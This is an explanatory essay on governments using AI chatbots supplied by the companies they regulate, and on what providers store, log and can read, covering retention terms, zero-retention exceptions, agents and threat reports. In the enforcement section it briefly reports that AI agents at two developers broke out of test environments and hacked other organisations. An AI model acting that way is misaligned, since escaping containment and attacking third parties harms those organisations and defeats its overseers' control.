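# AI Developers as Privileged Observers of Government Deliberation

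## Government use of AI services supplied by companies it oversees

Generative AI services answer questions and produce text on request. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. Legislators, judges and civil servants began to use them soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, mostly for research, summaries and first drafts, as other office workers do. Public bodies are now often clients of the companies they oversee, and they have powers that other customers lack. A legislature can pass laws that bind these companies, a regulator can investigate and fine them, and a court can rule in lawsuits against them.

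Before an oversight body announces a decision, its officials deliberate by writing drafts, asking questions, raising doubts and considering options they later drop. This deliberation normally stays inside the institution. When officials use a chatbot for part of it, they send that part to an outside company, which may be the company they are deliberating about.

Suppose a legislative aide is working on a bill that would force the developers of large AI models to accept outside audits. The aide pastes the draft into a chatbot and asks which clauses the industry will attack, and which ones the bill's sponsor could give up in return for votes. The aide gets a useful answer in a few seconds, but the draft and the question about concessions are now on computers run by a company that the bill would regulate. The company's ability to read them is not evidence that anyone there has done so, and the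 company may have promised not to.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a reprint of a Washington Post investigation, describes an example from the summer of 2026. An aide to Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of the US House of Representatives, submitted an amendment to the annual defence bill with a summary that still contained a chatbot's time stamp and the words "Claude responded". Luna was untroubled and wrote that most staff use such tools. The chatbot's developer can have learned little from the summary, which was about to become public, but it could learn more if staff used the chatbot on an early draft.

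### What a hosted service is

All four products named above are hosted services, so the model runs in a data centre and not on the aide's laptop. The laptop sends the prompt, which is the aide's words and any attached documents, to the data centre over the internet. Encryption protects the prompt in transit, but the receiving computers normally decrypt it because an ordinary model cannot work on encrypted text. The operator's machines therefore hold the full text in readable form at least until the model has produced its answer. How long they keep it after that depends on the operator's retention rules.

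Supplying an AI service to a government can involve several companies. The developer trains the model. The provider, which may also be the developer, runs it for the customer. A reseller may hold the contract and send the bill without running anything. When a Senate aide uses ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI is both developer and provider, even if it rents the computers from a cloud company. According to Anthropic's *European Parliament expands access to their archives with Claude*, the Parliament's archive assistant uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a service in which Amazon offers models from several developers. In that case, Anthropic is the developer and Amazon is the cloud host.

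A product's name is therefore a poor guide to which company receives the text an official enters. Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models. The legal research tool CoCounsel, now owned by the publisher Thomson Reuters, started in 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-4. An official who avoids ChatGPT out of caution may still be using an OpenAI model through another firm, and whether OpenAI receives anything depends on the agreement between the two companies. Conversely, if an official uses a developer's model to work on a draft bill that would regulate that developer, the text may reach only the cloud company that hosts the model.

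### Why officials keep deliberation confidential

The oldest reason for keeping deliberation confidential is candour. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the case about the Watergate tapes, the US Supreme Court accepted that advisers speak less frankly when they expect the public to learn what they said, and that decisions suffer as a result. A second reason is bargaining position. If the sponsor of the audit bill would accept a weaker reporting duty in exchange for passage, an opponent who knows this has no reason to offer more. The same applies to a company that knows the lowest fine a regulator would accept. In the courts, the concern is fairness to the parties. A litigant who saw a judge's draft opinion before the other side did could rewrite their next filing around it, or settle before the ruling came out.

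These reasons apply unequally to chatbots. Candour suffers mainly when people expect publication, and an aide typing alone into a chatbot probably expects none and may even be franker because the chat is private. However, a single reader with a stake in the matter is enough to damage bargaining or fairness. An AI company has no stake in most government business, such as a county's road budget, but it has a large one in its own regulation, investigation or lawsuit.

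The European Commission, which enforces the European Union's AI Act, is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to Bloomberg. Reuters carried the news on 4 December 2026. Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that AI agents at both companies broke out of test environments during the summer and hacked other organisations. Proceedings could open in December or slip to January, and the Act allows fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Officially, the Commission has only requested information and is still assessing the answers. It is unclear whether the Act covers incidents of this kind. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this doubt in October, and Stanciuc notes that the Act exempts research. Either company would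 like to know how the Commission's lawyers privately rate that argument.

The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google's AI tools in December 2025, days after opening a similar one into Meta. Bloomberg Law's *Google Hit by EU Abuse of Dominance Probe Over AI Tools* (2025) reports that the Commission is examining whether Google imposed unfair terms on publishers and other content creators and favoured its own model over rivals'.

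US courts have been at least as active. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had earlier found that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, barred it from exclusive distribution deals for several products, including its Gemini app. The same month Judge William Alsup gave preliminary approval to a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and authors whose books it had copied. Congress is debating how to govern AI and calls the companies' leaders to testify. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Brad Smith appeared before a Senate committee in May 2025. The executive branch has acted too. In June 2026 it temporarily restricted access to several of Anthropic's most advanced models, as IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* reports. The Pentagon has also been in dispute with the company over the terms for military use of Claude.

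### Congress

In March 2026 the office of the Senate Sergeant at Arms, which handles the chamber's administration, approved Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT for use with Senate data. Since 2023, staff had been allowed to use ChatGPT and its rivals only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive material. An October 2025 policy created separate tiers for non-sensitive data and official Senate data, and the three chatbots were the first products approved for the official tier. FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data* reports this history, citing Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that helps legislatures use technology, for its description of the tiers. The Senate has published neither the policy nor a list of approved tools. Wilson complained that this makes it hard to hold either chamber to account.

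The approval memo is public only because reporters obtained it. 404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use* contains the full text. Every Senate employee can use Copilot and get a free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT. The memo recommends Copilot for drafting, briefing material, research and analysis, which make up a good part of deliberation. It says that Copilot has no access to Senate data unless a user puts the data in a prompt, and that this data stays within Microsoft's government cloud. These assurances are useful, but when an aide pastes a draft into Copilot, the draft is still on a system that Microsoft runs. The memo has no comparable description of where data goes when employees use Gemini or ChatGPT.

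The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025 and opened them to offices in January 2026, and roughly half are now in use. It has also approved ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. House guidance forbids staff to enter sensitive material such as constituents' information, to make deepfakes or personnel decisions with a chatbot, or to let one finalise legislation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's account of these rules does not make clear whether the aide with the audit bill could enter the draft into a chatbot. An unpublished draft may well be "sensitive material", but the guidance's example is personal data, and a chatbot may help to write a bill as long as it does not finalise it.

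Practice is looser than the rules. Most of the staff the Post interviewed did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case in which either chamber had disciplined someone for breaking them. One former senior House aide described his office's use as a "free-for-all". Some uses come close to the core of oversight. A congressional subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write lawmakers' questions for them. Another aide loaded years of text messages and phone contacts into a personal Claude account to build a database of every reporter he had dealt with. A personal account is not covered by any terms the House has negotiated, so the company's ordinary consumer terms apply.

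Other uses matter little in this respect. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who has proposed stricter laws for technology companies, looks up demographic information in ChatGPT, and a press secretary asked Claude for a list of local television stations. Congress also has a reason to adopt these tools. People familiar with House operations told the Post that Congress has to keep pace with an executive branch that is putting AI into everything, or it will not be able to oversee that branch properly. This is a fair argument, and it means that abstaining would weaken oversight too.

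Some offices have written stricter rules of their own. Senator Elissa Slotkin's staff must take AI training, may not upload personal information about constituents or the senator, and face unannounced checks. State legislatures often have no rules. Amber Hulse, a state senator in South Dakota, where legislators have no full-time staff, uses AI to research policy and write legislation.

### Courts

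Researchers at Northwestern University surveyed a random sample of 502 bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges from a list of 1,738 federal judges, and 112 responded in December 2025. Of those who responded, 61.6% used at least one of the AI tools listed in the survey in their judicial work, but only 5.4% used one daily and another 17% weekly, according to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026).

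Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) lists products from both AI developers and legal publishers. The most common tool among judges was the AI research feature in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, at 38.4%. ChatGPT came second at 28.6%, or 32 judges, and one respondent reported using Claude. When a judge reports using Westlaw, the answer identifies the seller but doesn't show whether the feature runs on an outside developer's model or, if so, whose.

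Few judges used the tools for the decision itself. Thirty percent used AI for legal research and 15.5% for reviewing documents. Only 1.8% (two judges) used it to draft orders, opinions or other filed documents, and 4.5% said that AI informed their decisions. But research questions can also reveal something about a judge's likely decision, for example when a judge asks for cases on one narrow defence a week before ruling.

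With 112 answers, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, and judges with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. When the researchers asked what judges used AI for, 50.9% answered that they did not use it in their work, yet only 38.4% had said they never used any of the listed tools. Perhaps some judges do not think of a feature inside Westlaw as AI, in which case they may also not think of it as sending their questions to a model. The judges knew even less about their clerks' use of AI, and several were unsure what their staff did. About a quarter (24.1%) had no official policy for their chambers, while 20.4% formally prohibited AI, in some cases with exceptions for legal research.

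### Agencies and the one-dollar offers

In 2025 the General Services Administration, the US government's central purchasing agency, set up a programme called OneGov, through which several AI developers offered federal agencies a year of access for $1 or less, so price was no obstacle. Anthropic made its $1 offer in August 2025 to all three branches of government, including Congress and the courts. It is unclear whether OpenAI, Google or Microsoft gave the Senate similar terms, as none of them supplied details when FedScoop asked.

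The one-dollar price alone is weak evidence that a company wants to watch the government at work, because software companies have long given their products away to win customers who will later pay. An offer also doesn't always lead to use. Four months after Anthropic had included the courts in its offer, only one of the 112 judges used Claude. But the low price did remove the budget decision, which is one of the points at which an institution would normally ask what it was buying and from whom.

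*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), a pilot study, tracks governments' own use of AI through the documents they publish. Its material includes notices and rules that mention AI from the Federal Register (the US government's official journal), essays from the US Army's journal Military Review, and news items from the White House science office. Work of this kind can suggest that officials had help from AI with a text, but it cannot identify the provider that received the draft or show what else the officials typed.

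### The European Parliament

The European Parliament treats different uses of AI differently. Its archive assistant makes more than 2.1 million official documents searchable and is still featured on the archive's site. *How not to deploy generative AI*, from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, criticises the Parliament for testing the system on only thirty questions, all in French, and for skipping assessments that should have come first. The confidentiality risk is mild, though, because the documents are public and anyone can use the assistant. A provider could learn only which users are interested in which topics.

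The Parliament has been more careful with live work. In February 2026 its IT department disabled the AI features built into lawmakers' work devices. The department could not guarantee the security of data uploaded to AI companies' servers and was still assessing how much information those companies received, according to an email described in *European Parliament blocks AI on lawmakers' devices, citing security risks* (Whittaker, 2026). The Parliament has also demonstrated its own platform, the EPGenAI Hub, to members and staff. TechRadar's *Parliament has not been immune to AI slop* lists Meta's Llama, a small model from the French company Mistral, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet among the hub's models. Llama can run on the Parliament's own computers, but ChatGPT and Claude need outside hosting because their developers do not release them for download. Employees may not enter sensitive information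 into AI tools.

The European Parliament's internal market committee questioned one of the Parliament's own suppliers on 14 July 2026, when Anthropic employee Donny Greenberg appeared at a hearing. IAPP reports that members pressed Greenberg on the security of the company's products, and that the American restrictions of the previous month led them to ask about Europe's reliance on foreign AI. Australia has taken a different approach with GovAI Chat, which the OECD's *GovAI Chat* (2026) describes as a government-controlled tool built specifically for its public servants.

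### What officials type

Licences and surveys show that officials use chatbots but reveal little about what they write in their prompts. The best evidence of that comes from *GovChat*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. *GovChat* catalogued chatbot deployments at 53 federal agencies, all 50 states and 77 local governments, then used public records requests to obtain logs of 3,216 conversations. The conversations date from 2023 to 2026 and come from 15 state and local jurisdictions in Texas, California, Washington, Georgia and Minnesota.

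| Use | Conversations | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Policy analysis | 651 | 20.2% |
| Contracting | 508 | 15.8% |
| Public outreach | 319 | 9.9% |

Officials also used the chatbots for ordinary office work such as drafting emails. But one conversation in five concerned policy analysis, which is a form of deliberation, and in contracting, a bidder would benefit from knowing what the buyer is thinking. The researchers also found that officials asked the chatbots to make value-laden judgements. From those prompts, a provider may learn where an official is undecided as well as what the official is working on. Separately, 19% of the legal citations that the chatbots produced contained errors.

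A journalist's records requests in Washington state turned up similar material. Online Journalism Awards' *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* describes thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs in which local officials produced policy documents, talking points and responses to audit recommendations.

None of these logs come from Congress, a federal court or the European Commission. A city planning department has no authority over OpenAI, and its prompts may differ from an antitrust lawyer's in ways outsiders can't measure. The method of collection probably also skews the sample towards harmless material, because public records laws commonly let governments withhold drafts and internal advice. If governments withheld such material here, sensitive deliberation would make up a larger share of what the providers received than of what the researchers saw.

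## What the provider records when an official sends a prompt

Suppose a law clerk attaches a draft ruling to a prompt and asks a chatbot to find gaps in the reasoning, and the chatbot's developer is the defendant in the case. Within a minute, copies of the draft may exist in a chat history, a file store and a misuse log, each with its own deletion date. The number of copies depends more on the account type and the features the clerk has switched on than on the brand of chatbot.

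### From the clerk's screen to the model

The encryption that protects the draft in transit ends at the first server that holds the key, and that server may belong to a subcontractor. OpenAI's API lets customers send prompts to a model from their own software instead of the chat window. For requests to the API's US and European addresses, OpenAI uses a service from the network company Cloudflare to keep decryption within the chosen region, according to the API documentation as of November 2026.

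An ordinary model needs the draft in readable form. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers learned in training. The model runs these lists through many layers of arithmetic to predict the next token of its answer. The numbers for "infringement" are useful because the word appeared in many training sentences. Encryption turns the same word into characters that look random and differ with every key. The model has not learned what those characters stand for, so it could only return nonsense.

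Customers of Google Workspace, an office suite, can encrypt files with keys Google does not hold. Google states in its privacy guide of 26 May 2026 that none of its systems or employees can then read the content, and it suggests the feature as a way to keep Gemini away from sensitive files. The clerk could hide the draft from Google this way, but then Gemini could not check the reasoning.

While the model works, the provider's computers hold more than the clerk sent. The chat application adds its own instructions, earlier messages and anything it has looked up. Programs called classifiers score the prompt, and often the answer, for signs of forbidden use. The computers may also cache intermediate numbers the model calculated from the draft, so that it can answer a second question about the draft faster. OpenAI lets such caches last up to 24 hours. The October 2026 version of *Gemini Enterprise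 Agent Platform and zero data retention* gives the same limit for Google's caches. On some models, Google moves part of the cache to disk when memory runs out. Customers can turn Google's caching off.

### The copies that remain

Under the November 2026 rules in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a saved chat stays in the clerk's account until someone deletes it or a workspace policy removes it. If the clerk deletes it on 10 December, it disappears from the screen at once, but OpenAI has until 9 January to erase it from its systems. ChatGPT can save the uploaded draft separately, in which case deleting the chat does not delete the draft. After the clerk deletes that file too, it may remain in backups for up to 30 more days.

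OpenAI may keep the material longer for security or legal reasons, such as a court order. It may also keep chats that it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account. That process would do little to disguise a draft ruling, whose first page usually names the parties and the judge.

The misuse log is separate from the chat history. By default, OpenAI's API log can hold prompts, answers and classifier results for up to 30 days, even if the customer's software saves nothing. Microsoft, which runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud, described a more selective system in October 2025. When its software detects signs of misuse, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review. Microsoft stores the text it sends to human reviewers, but not text reviewed only by software. In February 2025, a Microsoft employee told a customer that the storage limit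 was 30 days (Singh (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*).

Even a log kept for only 30 days can contain a draft ruling when it is most valuable to a litigant, in the weeks before the judge issues it. If the ruling comes three weeks after the clerk's prompt, the log contains the draft for the whole time it is secret.

### Storage and training

Guidance for officials often fails to distinguish storing a prompt from training on it. Storage only requires keeping a copy, while training uses the text to adjust a model's parameters. The judicial guidelines in *Thinking About Using Generative AI?*, from the Illinois ARDC, the state's regulator of lawyers, tell judges that a prompt to a public tool "is being handed over to the technology" and should contain nothing confidential. This is sensible advice for a free account, but it does not help a judge work out whether a given tool's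 developer will store the prompt, train on it or do both.

Providers often store prompts that they do not use for training. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, but it still keeps the 30-day log. OpenAI does not train on temporary chats in ChatGPT but may keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to its undated help article *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. The consumer version of Gemini allows both storage and training by default. If the user turns off activity saving, Google still stores new chats for 72 hours but does not train on them unless the user sends feedback, according to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* as of May 2026.

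A promise not to train on prompts is meant to prevent sentences from the draft ruling from appearing in another user's chat. It does not cover the stored copy, which matters more here because someone at the company with access could read the full ruling, including its date and the names of the parties.

### Default terms by product

Providers can keep chats from consumer accounts for long periods. Google keeps consumer Gemini chats for 18 months unless the user changes the setting. If human reviewers have examined a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even after the user deletes the original. Anthropic removes deleted Claude chats from its systems within 30 days, according to its privacy policy as quoted in 2026 by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to such documents.

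In products for organisations, an administrator often chooses the retention period. Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain* summarises Microsoft's guidance of August 2026, which says administrators can set how long Copilot keeps prompts and answers. In 2024 Microsoft stated that the office version of Copilot checked for abuse in real time and had been opted out of the storage for human review described above. Anthropic's business terms include exceptions with unusually long retention periods. As of June 2026, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says the company may keep flagged text for two years and the related classifier scores for seven.

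Under its cloud terms, Google may log prompts that its classifiers flag, but in November 2026 it exempted customers with a negotiated master agreement by default. The exemption therefore covers a ministry with such an agreement but not a small public office that accepted the standard terms online.

| Product | Default storage of text | What may last longer | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer | Until deleted, then up to 30 days | Text needed for security or legal duties | OpenAI, November 2026 |
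| Claude, consumer | Up to 30 days after the user deletes a chat | Exceptions apply | ConductAtlas, 2026 |
| Gemini, consumer | 18 months, or 72 hours with activity saving off | Human-reviewed chats, up to 3 years | Google, May 2026 |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Workspace policy, then up to 30 days | Text needed for security or legal duties | OpenAI, November 2026 |
| Claude for Work | Until deleted, then up to 30 days | Flagged text, 2 years; scores, 7 years | Anthropic, June 2026 |
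| Gemini app, business and public sector | 18 months; administrators can choose 3 or 36, or turn history off (72 hours) | User feedback, up to 18 months | Google, May 2026 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Administrators decide | No stored misuse samples as of 2024 | Collab365, August 2026; Microsoft, 2024 |
| OpenAI API | Misuse log, up to 30 days | Text needed by law or to prevent harm | OpenAI, November 2026 |
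| Claude API | Up to 30 days | Flagged text, 2 years; scores, 7 years | Anthropic, June 2026 |
| Gemini models on Google Cloud | Cache, up to 24 hours | Flagged prompts, up to 90 days | Google, October 2026; Google, November 2026 |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud | Only what optional features save | Flagged samples, up to 30 days | Microsoft, October 2025; Singh, February 2025 |

Anthropic's documents differ somewhat on how long the company keeps Claude API conversations. The June article gives 30 days as the standard period, whereas the November version of *API and data retention* states that the company does not retain conversations by default, except for its most capable models. An office that relies on conversations not being retained should have that in its contract.

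AI products sold to or approved for government do not necessarily store data for less time. Google applies its Workspace terms to public-sector customers as well as businesses. It also advertises that Gemini has FedRAMP High authorisation, the US government's most demanding security approval for cloud services that handle unclassified data. That approval concerns how well a company protects a system, and a well-protected system can still hold copies that are 18 months old. The Senate's assurance that Copilot data stays in Microsoft's government cloud also doesn't specify how long the data is kept.

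Anthropic can keep the scores for seven years, five years longer than the flagged text. OpenAI logs classifier results alongside prompts and keeps both for 30 days by default. The Google and Microsoft terms in the table set no separate period for classifier results. A score may show that a court's account sent something resembling, for instance, instructions for a cyberattack, although no one could reconstruct a ruling from it. Officials could easily send such text while doing their jobs. A Commission lawyer investigating how AI agents hacked other organisations may have to paste in the attack records, and a classifier may flag them.

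These terms can change quickly. In April 2025, Google told Workspace customers that Gemini did not save their prompts or responses. By May 2026, Gemini in Docs and Gmail kept conversation history for at least 90 days, and indefinitely if the administrator chose. A risk assessment from April 2025 would have been wrong by then, even if the office had changed nothing.

### When a cloud company runs another developer's model

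Which company handles an official's text can depend on the service used to reach the model, even when the model is the same. Anthropic offers Claude through several cloud services and names the "data processor" for each, meaning the company that handles data on the customer's instructions. On Amazon Bedrock, the service behind the European Parliament's archive assistant, the processor is Amazon. On Claude Platform on AWS, a separate product also sold through Amazon's cloud, it is Anthropic. Google Cloud likewise has one version of Claude that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages.

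Microsoft's catalogue can cause similar confusion. Microsoft states that prompts to the OpenAI models it hosts are not available to OpenAI. But if the clerk's office picks Claude from the same catalogue, Anthropic is the data processor. An official who has learned that "Microsoft keeps it in-house" could wrongly assume that this applies to Claude too.

The newest models come with more logging. As of November 2026, when a customer uses Claude Fable, Claude Mythos or OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra or Luna models on Google's cloud, Google logs every prompt and answer and keeps them for up to 30 days, unless the model's developer has approved an exemption. Under its *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, last modified on 30 July 2026, Google stores this text outside the customer's account, regardless of the customer's earlier storage choices. Anthropic states that retained data from its most capable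 models stays in Google's environment, but Google requires customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to share the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Both statements can be true if Anthropic's monitoring tools work on data stored at Google. An official who read only Anthropic's statement would probably conclude that Anthropic never sees the text.

### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Zero data retention removes most stored copies of the draft ruling, but the provider's machines still decrypt it and process it as readable text, and classifiers still score it. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises that it will not keep prompts or answers after processing a request and that its staff cannot review them. Anthropic makes a similar promise, with exceptions for complying with the law and combating misuse or harm.

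Most officials who type into an ordinary chat window do not have zero data retention. OpenAI offers it to approved API customers and has never applied it to consumer plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Anthropic excludes the chat interfaces of its team and enterprise products, except for its programming tool. A court that wants this protection would therefore need software that sends prompts through the API. If it buys that software from a legal publisher, the publisher controls the setting, according to an Illinois ARDC guide for lawyers that draws on provider terms from late 2025. The guide adds that a misuse log may persist, often for 30 days, even when the provider has set the model to retain nothing. OpenAI's version now covers both the model and the misuse log, but a publisher that advertises "zero retention" may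 mean only the model.

The exceptions to zero-retention agreements differ by company. Anthropic may keep flagged text for up to two years, and it keeps classifier results in any case. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them. It may also withdraw zero retention from a customer on particular models, after written notice, where this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store text that its classifiers flag and let staff read it.

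Zero retention is not normally available for some models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six in November 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2, for which Anthropic requires at least 30 days' retention and allows zero retention only as a temporary exception. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, which Anthropic cannot connect unless it retains them. For example, someone might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work.

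OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed to store the text with the customer instead. In OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, automated checks run across related prompts in storage that the customer controls, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of any alert. OpenAI's API documentation listed it as an option by November 2026. Anthropic planned to introduce its own version in phases from autumn, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The lasting copy of the court's draft would then be in storage the court controls, although the model would still process the text on the provider's computers.

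Customers can partly check whether the protection is on. Microsoft customers with permission to turn off abuse storage can confirm that the "ContentLogging" setting reads "false", and Anthropic shows the retention period in the account settings. These displays can catch a mistake in the court's configuration, but the provider produces them, so they don't independently prove what its servers store.

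### Features that need storage

Many useful features require the provider to keep some data. OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude their file services from zero retention. Google's Deep Research agent, which carries out long searches, keeps prompts and session data for seven days. Customers cannot turn this off, though they can delete a session early. When Gemini consults Google Search, Google may store the resulting queries for three days, without linking them to the customer. When Gemini consults Google Maps, Google stores the prompt, context and output for 30 days. Memory is a partial exception, because Anthropic's API has a memory tool that keeps the notes on the customer's own systems.

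One of Google's APIs saves conversations unless the customer's programmer tells it not to. An office with a zero-retention agreement can also step outside that agreement without noticing. If it uses a feature that the agreement does not cover, Anthropic's API returns no error, and Anthropic stores the data under that feature's own rules. For example, if a programmer at the court lets Claude run code on the draft ruling, Anthropic may hold the data for up to 30 days. Customers under Anthropic's arrangement for US health data normally do get an error when they request a feature that the arrangement does not cover.

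### Agents connected to mailboxes and shared drives

In the cases described so far, the provider receives roughly what the clerk chose to send. If the clerk uses an agent, a model that carries out a task in several steps and can use tools such as file search or email, the provider can also receive material the clerk did not choose.

If the clerk types "Which points in the draft are still open?", the software searches the files and messages the clerk has permission to open, ranks the results and adds the best matches to the prompt. *The life of a prompt* (Chilakapati and Camery, 2024) describes Gemini drawing on an organisation's files and email to answer questions, and by May 2026 Google's list of searchable sources also included calendars and chat messages. Along with the clerk's eight words, the model might receive two earlier drafts, a memo from another clerk who disagrees with the outcome,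 and an email in which the judge wonders whether the damages will survive an appeal. An agent may repeat the process several times, opening one document, sending its text to the model and then fetching another.

The model can retrieve only files the clerk has permission to open, but those permissions are often wider than the task requires. A shared drive may contain files from every case the chambers has handled. If the search picks a file from the wrong case, the model processes that file too.

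How much new information the provider receives depends on where the files were stored before. If a court keeps its mail in Google Workspace, Google already stores that mail, so when a clerk uses Gemini, Google mainly gains the clerk's question and the selection of relevant documents. If the clerk connects ChatGPT or Claude to the same mailbox, a second company receives text it did not have before. The companies that run any outside tools the agent calls may also keep copies under their own policies.

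Disconnecting the agent doesn't undo this. OpenAI says in an undated help article that material from a connected app stays stored with the chat until the user deletes the conversation. Anthropic's hosted agents keep session transcripts until the customer deletes them, as of November 2026. When its office agent, Cowork, runs on an employee's own machine, the transcripts available to the organisation's compliance staff are kept for six years by default. Google lets Workspace administrators separately block Gemini from searching mail, files, calendars or chats, but Gemini can still process a document that the clerk has open or links to in the prompt.

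## Who at the company can see the records, and what usage data alone reveals

AI companies store far more text than their staff could read. People were already sending millions of messages a day in 2024, according to *Clio*, an Anthropic paper (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). Staff are therefore unlikely to come across a law clerk's draft ruling by chance, but several groups of them may have a reason to open it.

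Safety reviewers check text that software has flagged as possible misuse. Engineers may need to see the request that caused a fault, and support staff may open a conversation when a customer complains about an answer. Lawyers collect records to comply with court orders. Some of these people may work for contractors. In 2025, OpenAI's privacy terms for API customers allowed employees to access records for engineering support, misuse investigations and legal compliance, and outside contractors to access them only to review for misuse.

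Companies typically limit this access by requiring approval for each request, so that staff can't browse freely. They also lock down workstations to make text harder to copy out, and log access so that an auditor can later see who opened what. They can also separate the teams that read prompts from those that could profit from the contents. Legal departments are probably the hardest to separate, because the same department may retrieve records for a court and defend the company against a regulator.

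### Microsoft's review procedure

Suppose the Commission lawyer investigating the hacking incidents pastes the attack records into an OpenAI model on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft's software flags them. According to Microsoft's October 2025 description of the process, the text is then stored in the customer's region and labelled as that customer's. After a team manager approves access, a reviewer looks up individual prompts by their request IDs on a secure workstation. Only authorised Microsoft employees may do this, and for models deployed in the European Economic Area, those employees must be located there.

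The lookup by ID is probably the most useful of these controls for an overseer, because a reviewer who was curious about the Commission's plans could not search the store for the word "Commission". However, reviewers may also open prompts that the software did not flag if they belong to a suspicious pattern of use. If the lawyer had asked in the same session whether the AI Act covers such incidents, that question might be part of the pattern.

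The procedure protects the lawyer better against a nosy employee than against a decision by Microsoft's management, because the manager who approves the request also works for Microsoft and the procedure doesn't include asking the customer. Microsoft's office products do have an optional feature, Customer Lockbox, that requires the customer's approval before a support engineer can see data. The procedure also doesn't specify what reviewers may tell colleagues in the legal or public policy departments, although other Microsoft rules may cover this.

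Approved customers can opt out of human review, but if the automated checks find signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may restrict the account or ask the customer to turn human review back on. An office that investigates cyberattacks may therefore find it harder than most to stay opted out.

### Officials' prompts in published threat reports

OpenAI has repeatedly read the working prompts of people linked to foreign governments and published what it found. In early 2025 it banned accounts whose operators were writing sales pitches for a surveillance tool. They claimed the tool sent reports about protests in the West to Chinese security services, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Finds Evidence AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT*. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports that by June OpenAI had disrupted ten covert operations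 in three months, four of them probably Chinese.

Some of this material was deliberation in the strict sense. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, who wanted help with a proposal for a system to warn of travel by people classed as "Uyghur-related" and high-risk. The system would compare transport bookings with police records. OpenAI had the proposal but could not find out whether any agency had adopted it.

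OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the most detailed case. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who is now prime minister. The plan had six parts, including sending politicians complaints from fake foreign residents and spreading praise for conditions in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused, but two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

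OpenAI's investigators compared the plan with the report and found that all six themes except Inner Mongolia appeared in both. They also read the user's estimate that social media platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. They then searched the web and found memes and hashtags that matched the description. OpenAI's principal investigator, Ben Nimmo, told reporters that the operation "revealed a lot about China's strategy", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

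OpenAI learned from one user account what an agency had planned, which part it had dropped and how someone at the agency rated the results. If a legislative aide used a single account from the first draft of the audit bill to the final summary, the AI's developer could in principle learn the same things about the bill.

OpenAI cited its usage policies to justify the bans. The Independent reported that the accounts banned in October 2025 had broken rules on national security uses. OpenAI also argues that it should keep authoritarian governments from using AI to control their citizens. OpenAI does not offer its models in China, and some of the users hid their location to get access. The October users appeared to be acting as individuals rather than as part of an official rollout. A legislature with a negotiated contract is in a very different position, and none of these reports shows OpenAI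 reading the prompts of one. The reports do show that OpenAI's staff can connect prompts written weeks apart, work out who the user probably works for and understand what that employer is trying to do.

OpenAI had its own stake in the subject of its report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). One group of ChatGPT accounts probably belonged to a Chinese contractor working for provincial governments. Its operators used ChatGPT to write posts that blamed AI data centres for Americans' electricity bills, and to edit work reports on how to avoid detection by Facebook. OpenAI tied a second group to social media accounts that said ChatGPT user data had been compromised, a claim OpenAI calls entirely false.

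Exposing covert propaganda is a public service, and OpenAI also bans accounts for covert campaigns on other subjects. But it has a stake in this case because it needs data centres, and it chose the accounts, read the prompts and wrote the public interpretation. It described the campaign as a test of narratives against "a foundation of US technological leadership", although the posts had attracted almost no attention.

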